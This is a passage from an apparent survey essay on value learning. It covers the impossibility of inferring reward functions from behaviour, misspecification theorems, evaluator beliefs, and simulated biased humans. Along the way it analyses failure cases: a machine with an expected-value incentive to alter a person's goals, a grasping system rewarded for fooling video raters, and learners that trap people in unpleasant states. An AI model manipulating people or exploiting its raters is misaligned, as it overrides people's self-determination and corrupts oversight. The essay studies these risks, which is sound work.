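The argument so far shows that bad pairs are close to the simplest. For Occam's razor to choose one of them over the sensible pair, the sensible pair must also be noticeably more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and their supporting arguments are mostly qualitative. They say that formally defining a sensible pair would probably already solve the problem.

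Their main argument is that a sensible pair contains detailed information about the person's mistakes. From the pair, one can compute how far the person falls short of their own values in every state. This shortfall is always zero for the indifferent and greedy pairs and the same at every step for the anti-greedy pair, but it varies in complicated ways for a sensible pair. For instance, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay, and a sensible pair has to specify by how much, for which goods and for which people.

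They add that this information seems to depend on who is judging. In research they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Their last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour and have not found one.

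These arguments show that the sensible pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If the shortest program for π works by storing the person's values and applying a planner to them, the sensible pair would be about as short as any pair that generates π could be. The degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, because each would have to contain the sensible pair to generate π. One could also apply the conjecture's arguments to physics, by "explaining" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws.

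The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because physicists can do experiments to find out what a law implies under different starting conditions, whereas the learner already has the result of every possible experiment on the person's behaviour. It also seems unlikely that brains keep values and planning separate, so the shortest program for π may well not separate them either. Still, nobody has proved the conjecture, and the paper's title claims more than its theorems establish. The result about reversed pairs doesn't need the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, reversing it would add at most a constant to its complexity.

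### The agent with three buttons

Armstrong's post gives an example in which the learner knows the agent's complete algorithm as well as its behaviour. The agent can press button 0 or button 1, and an outside observer can press button X. The agent starts by pressing button 0 and switches buttons each time the observer presses X. After a large number of turns, it shuts off.

Three accounts of what the agent wants seem natural, and all of them match the same few lines of code. If it wants to press button 0, pressing X resembles coercive brain surgery. If it wants to press button 1, the first press of X frees it from something like tiresome social obligations. If X changes which button it enjoys, the agent is fully rational throughout.

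A reader objected that the example leaves out the biology that would decide between the accounts. If pressing X reduced the agent's evolutionary fitness, the reader argued, then X damaged the agent, and the first account would be better. This separates the accounts only by assuming that an agent's real goals are those that serve its reproduction, and Christiano thought nobody wants that answer for human beings.

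People are also vulnerable to things like button X, and an appendix to the paper uses the same framework to describe manipulation. Since π covers what a person does in every situation, it includes what they do after propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret under that function. A misleading advertisement is a mild example. However, the definition depends on having the right reward function. If the learner concludes that the person has come to value the advertised product, it finds no regret.

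A machine might have an incentive to override people even if it is nearly sure what they want. Suppose a rational person left alone achieves a value of 10 by her own standards. The machine could instead alter her so that she pursues some very easy goal, such as humming, with little harm to her other affairs, which still come to 9.5. The machine gives a probability of only 1% to the hypothesis that what she would pursue after the alteration is what she really values, but if that is true the result is worth 100. The expected value of altering her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so the machine alters her. If she is not fully rational to begin with, the machine can gain simply by taking over her decisions. (The formalism has no concept of mental integrity or self-determination, as Armstrong and Mindermann note.)

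### Ruling out the absurd pairs

The commenter with the knife used the morning's events to object to Armstrong. The commenter argued that one obvious example shows that the indifferent, anti-greedy and reversed pairs are wrong, and suggested giving the learner a set of such examples.

Armstrong agreed that it is easy to reject any particular reward function. The statement "people have preferences, and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational" rules out the degenerate pairs, and "this apparent preference is genuine" rules out the reversed one. But a great many wrong reward functions would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He argued that by the time the designers had added enough examples to exclude them all, they would have written the right reward function by hand.

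The commenter thought this underestimated his test, which excludes whole regions of possibilities at once. Armstrong replied that he would need to see the constraints spelled out before he had any confidence in them, and suspected they would look trickier the more explicit they became. The commenter then sketched a rule for scoring pairs. A pair would gain points if p(R) predicted what people do and avoid, and if R itself gave high rewards to what they do and low rewards to what they avoid. It would lose points for complexity in either part, especially in R.

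The rule does look tricky to apply to the smoker who may or may not want to quit. He smokes nearly every day, so R scores higher if it gives smoking a high reward, and the rule tends to favour the interpretation that he simply likes cigarettes. Someone could add "he doesn't really want this" to the examples, but they would have to decide that it belongs there. The sandwich case also requires such a decision, but seems not to because everyone already agrees about it.

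### Requiring the planner to be competent

Another commenter proposed a more general filter. The planner should be much better than chance at achieving what R rewards, it should run quickly, and R should be simple. This works well against the pairs in the table. The reversed planner is very bad at achieving −R, the indifferent planner has nothing to achieve, and the greedy pair's reward function is about as complicated as the person's entire behaviour. The commenter soon added a weakness, which is that the filter tends to pick out simple intermediate goals. For example, people pursue money competently in many circumstances, so a learner with this filter might conclude that money is what they want.

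Shah replied that extra assumptions do improve results, but designers would need to know that the assumptions always hold and that there are enough of them. He asked what would happen if human activity, through effects nobody yet understands, were making a terrible future more likely than random action would. A learner that assumed people are good at getting what they want might infer that people want that future.

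Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has developed a precise version of the competence idea. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) she says that she argues the opposite of Armstrong and Mindermann about whether one can infer a utility function from behaviour alone. Her measure of goal-directedness, g, compares the length of a description of a goal with the length of the programs that achieve it. Leaving out some details,

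g = (length of the shortest policy that does at least as well) − (length of the goal) − (length of the agent's beliefs)

where "length" means the shortest description in bits, and "does at least as well" means by the standard of the goal in question. Suppose a goal takes 1,000 bits to describe and the beliefs 500, and every policy that does as well as the agent takes at least 10,000 bits. Then g is 8,500, and attributing the goal to the agent explains a lot of behaviour cheaply. The greedy pair's reward function scores about zero, because it is as long as the policy it explains. The reversed reward function scores very low, since the person does badly by its standard and some trivial program would do as well.

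The measure is promising against contrived goals, but it has problems of its own. A reader of Kosoy's agenda pointed out that a short program can pursue a goal very effectively by searching through possible actions with an enormous amount of computation, yet it would get a low score. Kosoy answered that she regards the version without limits on computation as a toy model, and that a realistic version has to account for the computation used. Another reader questioned her conjecture that a sufficiently goal-directed agent has essentially one utility function. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture as stated is "obviously false", because one can set the utility function to zero for everything that follows some action the agent never takes, and the changed function will fit the agent's behaviour just as well. She suggested possible repairs. The example is a particular problem for ambitious value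 learning, because a system that improves on people will take actions that they never take.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a different measure and give algorithms for computing it. It can score behaviour against one known utility function or a class of them. They adapt it from an inverse reinforcement learning framework closely related to noisy rationality, so it too relies on an assumption about how goals lead to action. For the smoker, any measure of this sort would mainly reflect how reliably he obtains cigarettes.

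### Looking inside the head

If several pairs produce the same behaviour, perhaps examining the brain would show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to explore this. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet.

Alice may want to win the money, and call because she has worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to win Bob's affection by losing to him, and call because she has judged from his manner that she is probably behind. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both can lead a rational Alice to call.

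Alice's actions in this hand fit both explanations, but her algorithm could show which is right. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone reading the code would see whether she wanted to win or lose, as long as labels such as "chance of winning" mean what they appear to mean. Brains have no such labels, so somebody has to establish which activity in Alice's brain represents winning and which represents wanting to win.

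In a later exchange, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not without a function that maps a snapshot of the brain to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong replied only that a post on the question was coming. Given such a function, internal evidence can favour one account over another. But an algorithm may also be too simple to contain an answer, as the three-button agent shows.

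In practice, one could find out what Alice wants by watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but say that anyone who infers what she wants from that hand is already making many assumptions about people.

### Normative assumptions

People infer one another's preferences, and their conclusions often agree. Since the theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Examples include "people generally prefer not to be stabbed" and "regret usually indicates a mistake".

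The paper is less pessimistic than its title suggests. Noisy rationality is too strong an assumption, because people are biased, and simplicity alone is too weak. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions in between would let a learner infer the rest from data. When a commenter took Armstrong to be rejecting inverse reinforcement learning altogether, he answered that he wanted to make it work and that his research since the impossibility result had been an attempt to get around it.

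Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* develops the idea and contrasts two reasons for treating something as an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means treating an object as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. Armstrong's "preference stance" is for finding out what people want, so that one can satisfy those wants. A learner that predicts someone perfectly no longer needs the intentional stance, but it may not have begun to find out what that person wants.

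There may be no fact to find about what people value. *Learning values, or defining them?* illustrates this doubt with two questions: whether a teapot is orbiting the Sun somewhere between Earth and Mars, and who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Nobody has searched for the teapot, but it is either there or not. Everyone knows that Maradona scored with his hand, that the referee allowed the goal and that Argentina went through. But whether Argentina "properly" won depends on what one means by winning, so further evidence would not help.

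Researchers tend to write about value learning as if people have a true reward function that the method estimates. The essay argues that most methods instead define human values. Someone who believes in a true reward function will respond to a flaw by trying to make the method converge on that function better, while someone who sees the method as a definition will ask whether the definition is a good one. According to the essay, it makes sense to treat methods as definitions even if there are objective facts about value, since nobody has yet given a satisfactory definition of the true reward function.

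In his own agenda, published in 2019, Armstrong sets out to build such a definition openly. He starts with partial preferences, the limited comparisons people make when they picture two situations and judge one better. The smoker recoils when he pictures himself breathless at sixty, and is pleased when he pictures a cigarette after dinner. Armstrong would identify many such judgements, weight them, use the person's preferences about their own preferences to settle some of the conflicts, and combine the results into a utility function. Nearly every step needs a normative assumption, including the decision to start from these mental comparisons. Armstrong said that defining the assumptions was long and complicated work, and that nobody had yet specified them in enough detail to make inverse reinforcement learning work.

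### Recent formal work

Later formal work has mostly accepted the impossibility result and looked for useful assumptions to add. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes a person who maximises expected utility but faces an information cost, and so sometimes acts without knowing enough. If the learner observes this person in two or more environments with different rewards, it can derive inequalities that the person's utility and information cost must satisfy. These inequalities leave a set of possible answers for each, even though the planner's general form is given. The model allows only errors caused by limited attention, so the smoker's behaviour would have to be explained as a failure to gather enough information about smoking.

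*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes using a different kind of extra information, namely tasks whose reward someone already knows or can label. From people's behaviour on those tasks, the learner learns to infer rewards directly, without an explicit model of the planner. The method is practical when labels are easy to supply, as when an experimenter tells people which target to reach. It requires that people make the same sorts of mistake on the unlabelled tasks as on the labelled ones. For the decisions that matter most in ambitious value learning, such as how to run a city, nobody can supply the labels without first settling what people value.

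## Theorems on how wrong a model of human error can be

Designers have to assume some model of human behaviour, and none will be exactly right, so they need to know how accurate the model has to be. If a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong inferred values, designers can start with a crude model and improve it as they notice failures. If a slightly wrong model can lead to badly wrong values, they may not notice the error until the system has acted on those values.

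### Good predictions, wrong values

Machine learning works best on things engineers can observe and check, but a person's values are a hidden (or "latent") variable, and the learner sees only the behaviour those values help to produce. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains why predicting behaviour well does not guarantee inferring the right values. If a model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of it matches the truth, a learner that keeps improving its predictions will reach that setting with enough data (given some technical conditions). A misspecified model has no such setting, so the guarantee no longer holds.

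His illustration is a straight line fitted to data from a curve, such as y = x². The best line for values of x between 0 and 1 is y = x − 0.17, which is never wrong by more than 0.17 in that range. The best line between 2 and 3 is y = 5x − 6.17, which is just as accurate there. At x = 10 the true answer is 100, but the first line gives 9.8 and the second 43.8. Two learners with unlimited data can therefore arrive at slopes that differ by a factor of five, and neither is the true slope, because a curve has no single slope. Overfitting is a different problem, in which a model with too little data fits the noise. Here, more data from the same range would only make each learner's estimate of its own line more precise.

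A learner can get a hidden variable wrong even when the variable has a true value. Steinhardt gives the example of shoppers who prefer cold drinks on warm days, in data that do not include the temperature. A model might attribute the preference to something else that happened to vary with the weather, or treat the shoppers' preferences as weaker than they are. He warns that a variable called "the utility function" in a model is not necessarily one.

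Long-term plans cause similar trouble. Suppose a student does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. The false hypothesis that she enjoys boring work predicts what she does on 99% of days. The true hypothesis, that she dislikes the work and wants the goal, can fit her behaviour worse if the learner's model of planning is crude. For example, if the model predicts that people with distant goals take one day off in ten, the true hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 to what she does each day, or 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003 over 100 days. The false hypothesis gives 0.99 to each working day and 0.01 to the last day, or about 0.0037 overall. The evidence then favours the false hypothesis by about 140 to 1, and a system that accepted it would try to give her more boring work.

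A reader of Steinhardt's post objected that a capable learner would not keep fitting a straight line to curved data, but would try other shapes and settle on a quadratic. This is a good answer for the parabola, where the line's errors show up in the data, but a weaker one for people. Many pairs of planner and values fit a person's behavior perfectly, and a search for better predictions could end at any of them.

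Steinhardt suggests asking for good predictions across a wide range of possible situations, including ones that never occur. The two hypotheses about the student, for example, predict different behavior if someone offers her the goal without the work. He concedes that it is unclear how to train a system this way, because nobody observes the situations that never occur. Some rival explanations, such as taste and addiction in the smoker, might make the same predictions even across this range.

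### Two standards for a good enough answer

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors some common behavioural models can tolerate. The person has a true reward function R\*, which a true behavioural model g turns into a policy. The learner assumes some other model f. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward function R′ that would have produced the person's policy if f were right:

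f(R′) = g(R\*)

There are two standards for judging R′. The weaker one requires R′ and R\* to have the same best policies in the environment where the learner observed the person, which is enough for a system that can find a best policy. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which is necessary for a system that has to choose among imperfect policies. The model f tolerates g if the learner meets the chosen standard whatever the person's true reward function is.

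| The learner assumes | What it tolerates if only the best policies matter | What it tolerates if the whole ordering matters |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Nothing | Nothing |
| Noisy rationality | Any planner that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong noise level β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

(Maximal causal entropy is a relative of noisy rationality in which people maximise their reward plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably.)

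A made-up example shows how the two standards differ. A person has three options, worth 10, 9 and 0 to her. She takes the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, regardless of how good they are. A learner that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 infers that the first option beats each of the others by 2.9, the logarithm of 90/5. It identifies the best option correctly but ranks the other two as equal, so if the first option ran out, it might give her the one worth 0.

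A learner that assumes people always act optimally cannot account for any mistakes, because it treats every action a person chooses as one of the best available. If someone tries a worthless option even once, the learner has to conclude that the option is as good as any other.

Real people do not always meet even the lenient condition for noisy rationality, which requires that the action they choose most often in each situation be the best one by their own standards. The student who starts papers late against her own interests and the addicted smoker both fail to meet it. The ordering standard also requires a single noise level for all of a person's decisions. The driver who is more careful about music than about traffic violates this requirement, although a learner would still identify his best action in each case.

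### Impatience and false beliefs

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment, on either standard.

Suppose a man can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 1.3 after three steps. His discount factor is 0.9, so the later reward is worth 1.3 × 0.9³ = 0.9477 to him now, and he takes the 1. A learner that assumes perfect choice and a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the later reward by 0.99³, or 0.970, and concludes that the later reward is below 1.031. Given β and how often he makes each choice, a learner that assumes noisy rationality and the same discount factor of 0.99 infers an exact value for the later reward, 0.977.

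If the wait were only one step, the man would choose the later reward, because 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17, which is more than 1. The second learner calculates 0.977 × 0.99 = 0.967, so it gives him the reward of 1 immediately. The learner would also be wrong if his impatience were a mistake and he ought to discount at 0.99, because the later reward would then be worth waiting for even at three steps.

A person's wrong model of the environment causes the same kind of error. If a driver takes a bend too fast because he does not know the road is icy, a learner that assumes he knows will infer that he likes danger. People often have such false beliefs. Psychologists have found that people underestimate the effects of inertia on moving objects and overestimate their control over random events.

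Skalse and Abate prove these negative results for a very broad class of models. For the discount factor, the class includes every model in which moving reward between earlier and later steps leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as the ordering of policies stays the same. They expect most natural models to belong to this class.

They also find that even when the learner's model is exactly right, none of the three models guarantees that the learned reward function will still give the right optimal policies if the environment changes after learning. This weakens one of the main reasons for learning rewards, which is that they should carry over to new environments, such as from a dry road to an icy one.

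A mistake about the discount factor is sometimes harmless. For example, if only one kind of step ever brings any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, but few people have values that simple. The theorem also requires the best policies to be exactly the same, so even a tiny error counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2023 that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies, and left the question for later work.

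### How large the error can be

In the worst case, that presumption is false. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far the learned reward function can be from the true one.

The 2024 paper compares the two reward functions using a distance that ignores changes with no effect on how they order policies. Comparing their numbers directly would be misleading. Multiplying every reward by a million changes no choices, yet it makes the numbers very different. A reward function with values very close to zero is also numerically close to its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order. A distance of 0 means the same ordering, 1 means the opposite ordering, and 0.5 means the two functions are roughly unrelated, as almost any two reward functions are. A small distance also limits the regret from following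 the wrong function.

By this measure, a learner with the wrong discount factor cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, however close its discount factor is to the right one. The paper explains this with a three-state environment, which one can picture as a choice between staying in, worth 0, and going out, which affects both the evening and the next morning. These two reward functions use made-up numbers:

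| | Evening out | Next morning | Value of going out, discount 0.90 | Value of going out, discount 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great party, terrible hangover | 901 | −1,000 | 1 | −9 |
| Dreadful party, wonderful morning | −899 | 1,000 | 1 | 11 |

A person with a discount factor of 0.90 behaves identically in the two cases, with a mild preference for going out. A learner that assumes 0.91 therefore infers the same reward function in both. But at 0.91 the two cases call for opposite choices, so its answer must be wrong in at least one of them. As the rewards grow, the distance between the two cases approaches 1. A single answer cannot be closer than half that distance to both, which gives the figure of 0.5. The same result holds for closer discount factors, such as 0.900 and 0.901, if the rewards are larger.

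A similar theorem covers wrong models of the environment. On a slippery grid, an attempted step to the right lands straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each a third of the time. One reward function might give 1 for each landing, while another gives −1 for the straight landing and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid with no slipping, a step to the right gets 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

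The paper's third negative result concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. It applies to every model in which a small change in the reward function makes a small change in behaviour, including noisy rationality. If a driver eases off 50.1% of the time, such a model infers a slight preference for easing off over holding speed. Recording the rate as 49.9%, an error of 0.2 percentage points, reverses the inferred preference. Excluding reward functions that are close to zero does not help, because a reward function can contain large numbers and still make almost no difference between policies. For example, it might give 100 to everything and very slightly more to easing off.

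These results cover the worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions breaks the guarantee, even if the learner would do well on nearly all the others. The example in which evenings and mornings are worth about 1,000 and almost cancel out would fit few people. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that designers could avoid some of the problems by ruling out implausible reward functions, or by asking only for a high probability of success. Designers would then have to make sure that they had not ruled out the person's actual values. Misspecification can also cause trouble with more ordinary numbers. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, and in the choice between 1 and 1.3, a gap of 0.09 between two discount factors was enough to mislead the learner.

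### When a better model gives better values

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in a narrower setting. It describes the reward function by one or more parameters θ and measures the learner's error by the squared distance between the learned θ and the true one. It measures the behavioural model's error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones.

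The first result is negative. For any behavioural model and any data from a task with a continuous range of actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every state, but for whom the learner's error is more than half the largest possible error.

Their example is a dial that a person can set anywhere between 0 and 1. The true θ is close to 0, so low settings are best. The person's one quirk is that she enormously overrates a tiny region around 1. If that region were a trillionth of the dial wide, even a billionfold boost would lead her there less than once in a thousand choices, so the learner's model would be almost perfectly accurate. But if the data consist of a single choice from that region, the learner infers that θ is close to 1. Hong and colleagues point out that the quirk has to match the data exactly, and consider this unlikely in practice.

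Their positive result assumes that the probability of any action, viewed as a function of θ, has a single peak and falls away from it at some minimum rate. (The technical name is strong log-concavity.) A constant c measures how sharp the peak is, and then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average error of the behavioural model

If this condition holds, halving the model's error halves the bound. The condition means that once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it cannot become more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better.

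Hong and colleagues show that their condition can fail on a three-by-three grid where going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Human behavior can violate the condition too. Someone may skip the gym because she cares little about her health, or because she cares so much that she is resting an injury, so a learner that observes her absence has evidence for both extremes.

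The bound can also be very loose. When the only error is a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the average error of the behavioural model is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (gap between the discount factors) / [(1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor)]

The grid simulations had five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the simulated person's discount factor were 0.97, the formula would give about 670. Since θ lay between 1 and 4, the squared error could not exceed 9, so the guarantee would add information only if c were above about 150.

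The simulations gave much better results than this. In some, the person underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction, and in others the person cared too little about the future. Small errors in the behavioural model led to small errors in θ.

The researchers also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Many crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten players, then built behavioural models that mixed this policy with near-perfect play in different proportions. The closer the model was to the imitation policy, the better the learner inferred what the players were aiming for.

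This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to find, the horizontal position of the pad. The models also improved by moving directly towards the truth, which psychologists cannot do because they don't know the truth in advance. A real improvement might correct one bias and leave another in place.

Skalse and Abate criticise the earlier paper for measuring distance number by number and for not establishing when its condition on peaks is likely to hold. They also object to its assumption that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which excludes pairs like the two evenings out, which fit a person's behaviour equally well. This assumption explains much of the disagreement between the papers. Hong and colleagues describe the ambiguity that the later theorems depend on as a separate problem and set it aside.

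*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives some further support for optimism. In its simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often inferred rewards much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Designers may therefore gain a good deal from knowing that people are short-sighted, even if they don't know exactly how short-sighted.

### What an evaluator believes

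AI developers often ask people to rate a system's behaviour instead of observing what people do themselves. The ratings depend on what the raters think they have seen. In one early experiment, an AI system had to learn to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

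Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attaching each rating to what the evaluator believed had happened. They assume that people judge behaviour by its features, and that

rating = sum over features of (how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present) × (how much the evaluator likes it)

Suppose there are two features, "the hand is close to the ball" and "the hand is holding the ball", and an evaluator gives 10 to a clip in which she wrongly believes both are present. A learner that ignores her beliefs concludes that hovering in front of the ball is worth 10, while one that knows her beliefs concludes only that closeness and holding are together worth 10. If, in every clip, she believes either that both features are present or that neither is, the learner can never tell from more ratings how much each feature is worth.

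One clip from a better angle resolves the ambiguity. If she can see that the hand is close but empty and gives it 2, then closeness is worth 2, holding is worth 8, and the system earned only 2 for hovering in the first clip. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ambiguity disappears when adding and scaling the evaluator's beliefs about the clips can produce every combination of features that the environment allows.

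The result assumes that the learner knows what the evaluator believes about each clip and which features she cares about. Lang and Forré say that nobody has even an explicit list of those features. They show that a less exact model is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one allows, and if its beliefs cover the possible combinations. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI system, a preliminary proposal that they have not tested.

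The method also corrects ratings only for mistakes about what happened. If the evaluator sees everything correctly but is wrong about what is good for her, the method accepts her judgement. For example, an addicted smoker might praise a system for bringing him cigarettes, and the method would accept his rating.

### Means mistaken for ends

The student with 99 days of boring work illustrates a more general error, treating means as ends, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses mathematically. In the paper's own example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

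In their terms, the *reward* of a state is how good it is in itself, and its *value* also includes everything good that it is likely to lead to. A learner conflates the two when its reward function is a mixture:

learned reward = (1 − w) × true reward + w × value

Here w is between 0 and 1, and the learner may also rescale the result or add a constant. Marklund and colleagues show that in some environments even a small w leads to the worst possible outcome, although one might expect little harm from a system that earns credit for useful intermediate steps, since it would tend to do things the way a person does.

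The environment has three states, which we can picture as stages in a trainee's life. She waits 100 days on average for a place on a course, and each day of waiting is worth 0. A day on the course is worth −1. If she moves on, she qualifies the next day, which is worth 1,000, and then goes back to waiting. The full cycle lasts 102 days on average and is worth 999 in total, or about 9.8 a day.

Now suppose the learner wrongly gives the course day a reward of 10, which is 1% of the reward for qualifying. With that error, the full cycle appears to bring 1,010 over 102 days, or 9.9 a day, while staying on the course forever appears to bring 10 a day. So the system keeps her on the course, where she actually loses 1 a day. The general theorem for this environment is that, for any minimum degree of mixing, the same thing happens if qualifying is worth enough and the wait is long enough.

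A common method of learning rewards produces this mixing. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and the learner assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But people also care about what is likely to happen after a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward function is the value function plus a constant if each clip shows a single step, both clips start from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together. In the trainee's case, the system would then keep her on the course even if qualifying were worth only slightly more than 1. With longer clips, the learned function is a mixture of reward and value.

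The severe result about small amounts of mixing applies only to this three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings. They expect the problem wherever large rewards are hard to obtain again and there is an unpleasant but useful state that a system can stay in. Much of ordinary life fits this description, since people save, study and go to the dentist mostly for what comes afterwards. A system that observed only how reliably people did these things could arrange for them to spend nearly all their time doing them.

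## Simulated people whose values and biases are known

Theorems such as Skalse and Abate's mostly describe the worst errors that a wrong behavioural model can cause. To find out what happens in more ordinary cases, researchers simulate people. They choose a reward function and a bias, then compute how someone with those values and that bias would behave. The learning algorithm infers a reward function from this behaviour alone, and the researchers compare it with the one they chose.

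Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* explains why real people would not work for this. An experimenter cannot give a subject exactly one bias, because people have a mixture of them, including some that nobody has discovered yet. The experimenter also cannot look up the subject's true reward function to check whether the learner inferred it correctly. Asking subjects what they value doesn't solve this problem, because the same biases may distort their answers.

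### Alice's nine days

Steinhardt and Evans worked through a small example in a 2017 post on misspecified models. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which carries a penalty of 1, or relax, which carries none. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. After the ninth day she can no longer get R. The learner knows the penalty for working and has to infer R. Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth.

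One kind of learner assumes that Alice is rational apart from random noise. If R is comfortably above 1, the task is worth doing, and doing it today is always slightly better than doing it tomorrow. Alice would then put it off at most half the time, however noisy her choices were, so the probability of six days of relaxing in a row would be at most 1 in 64, or 1.6%. If R is 0, relaxing beats working by 1. With β = 3, she would relax 95% of the time, and the probability of six such days in a row would be about 75%. The record therefore favours R = 0 by about 48 to 1.

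The learner in the simulation also had to infer how noisy Alice's choices were, and after six days it assigned a very high probability to R being below 1. When she then did the work, its estimate of R was not much higher than its initial estimate, because it attributed all her behavior to heavy noise.

A second learner allowed for the possibility that Alice discounts the future hyperbolically. Some made-up numbers show why this matters. Let R be 2.5 and arrive the day after she works, ignore the tiny charge for delay, and let Alice divide anything d days away by 1 + d:

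| Plan | Cost as she sees it today | Reward as she sees it today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work today | −1 | 2.5 / 2 = 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Work tomorrow | −0.5 | 2.5 / 3 = 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Never work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each day, this Alice prefers doing the task tomorrow to doing it today, so she waits, and the next morning she faces the same choice. On the ninth day she can't put it off any longer, and she prefers doing it that day to never doing it. She relaxes for eight days even though she cares about the task, so those days are poor evidence that she doesn't care. In the simulation, the second learner never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Steinhardt and Evans add that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two learners.

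The second learner did well because the bias that produced Alice's behaviour was on its list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who misses a deadline because she underestimated how long her paper would take. A learner that tried to explain her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

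### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation specifies everything Alice can do each day and everything she knows. Records of real people lack this information, and Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner can go wrong before it even considers bias.

A value learner may misread what people do. If it treats an impossible action as one someone could have taken, it may infer that the person cares a great deal about avoiding that action. When learning from video, it also has to work out what the actions are. Steinhardt and Evans imagine footage of two pilots, one of whom hits back by reflex when attacked. Whether the blow is evidence about his values depends on mental processes that the camera doesn't record. An off-the-shelf program for labelling actions in video would have some answer built in, which the learner couldn't correct.

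A learner may also be wrong about what people know. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed has to find another purpose for the trip, so it may infer that they like walking. If someone keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords, a learner may infer from their keystrokes that they want to reset them repeatedly. The password case is harder to fix, because standard models of an agent with limited information assume that it remembers what it has seen, whereas people remember some strings of characters and forget others.

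Finally, the learner may not see enough of someone's life to recognise a long-term plan. Companies have many short records of different people but few long, continuous records of one person, and even those have systematic gaps. A student's browsing history shows her reading course notes most evenings, but it is less likely to show the exam she passed or the internship she got as a result.

This last point bears on the student from the previous section, who does 99 days of boring work for the sake of day 100. Steinhardt and Evans call it reasonable to object that a learner that understood her goal would also predict the details of her work better, and so would outperform other learners in the end. But they point to a precedent from language modelling, where linguists expected models that represented the tree structure of sentences to predict the next word better than models that treated text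 as a simple sequence. For years, the sequence models predicted better.

### Failed plans and human observers

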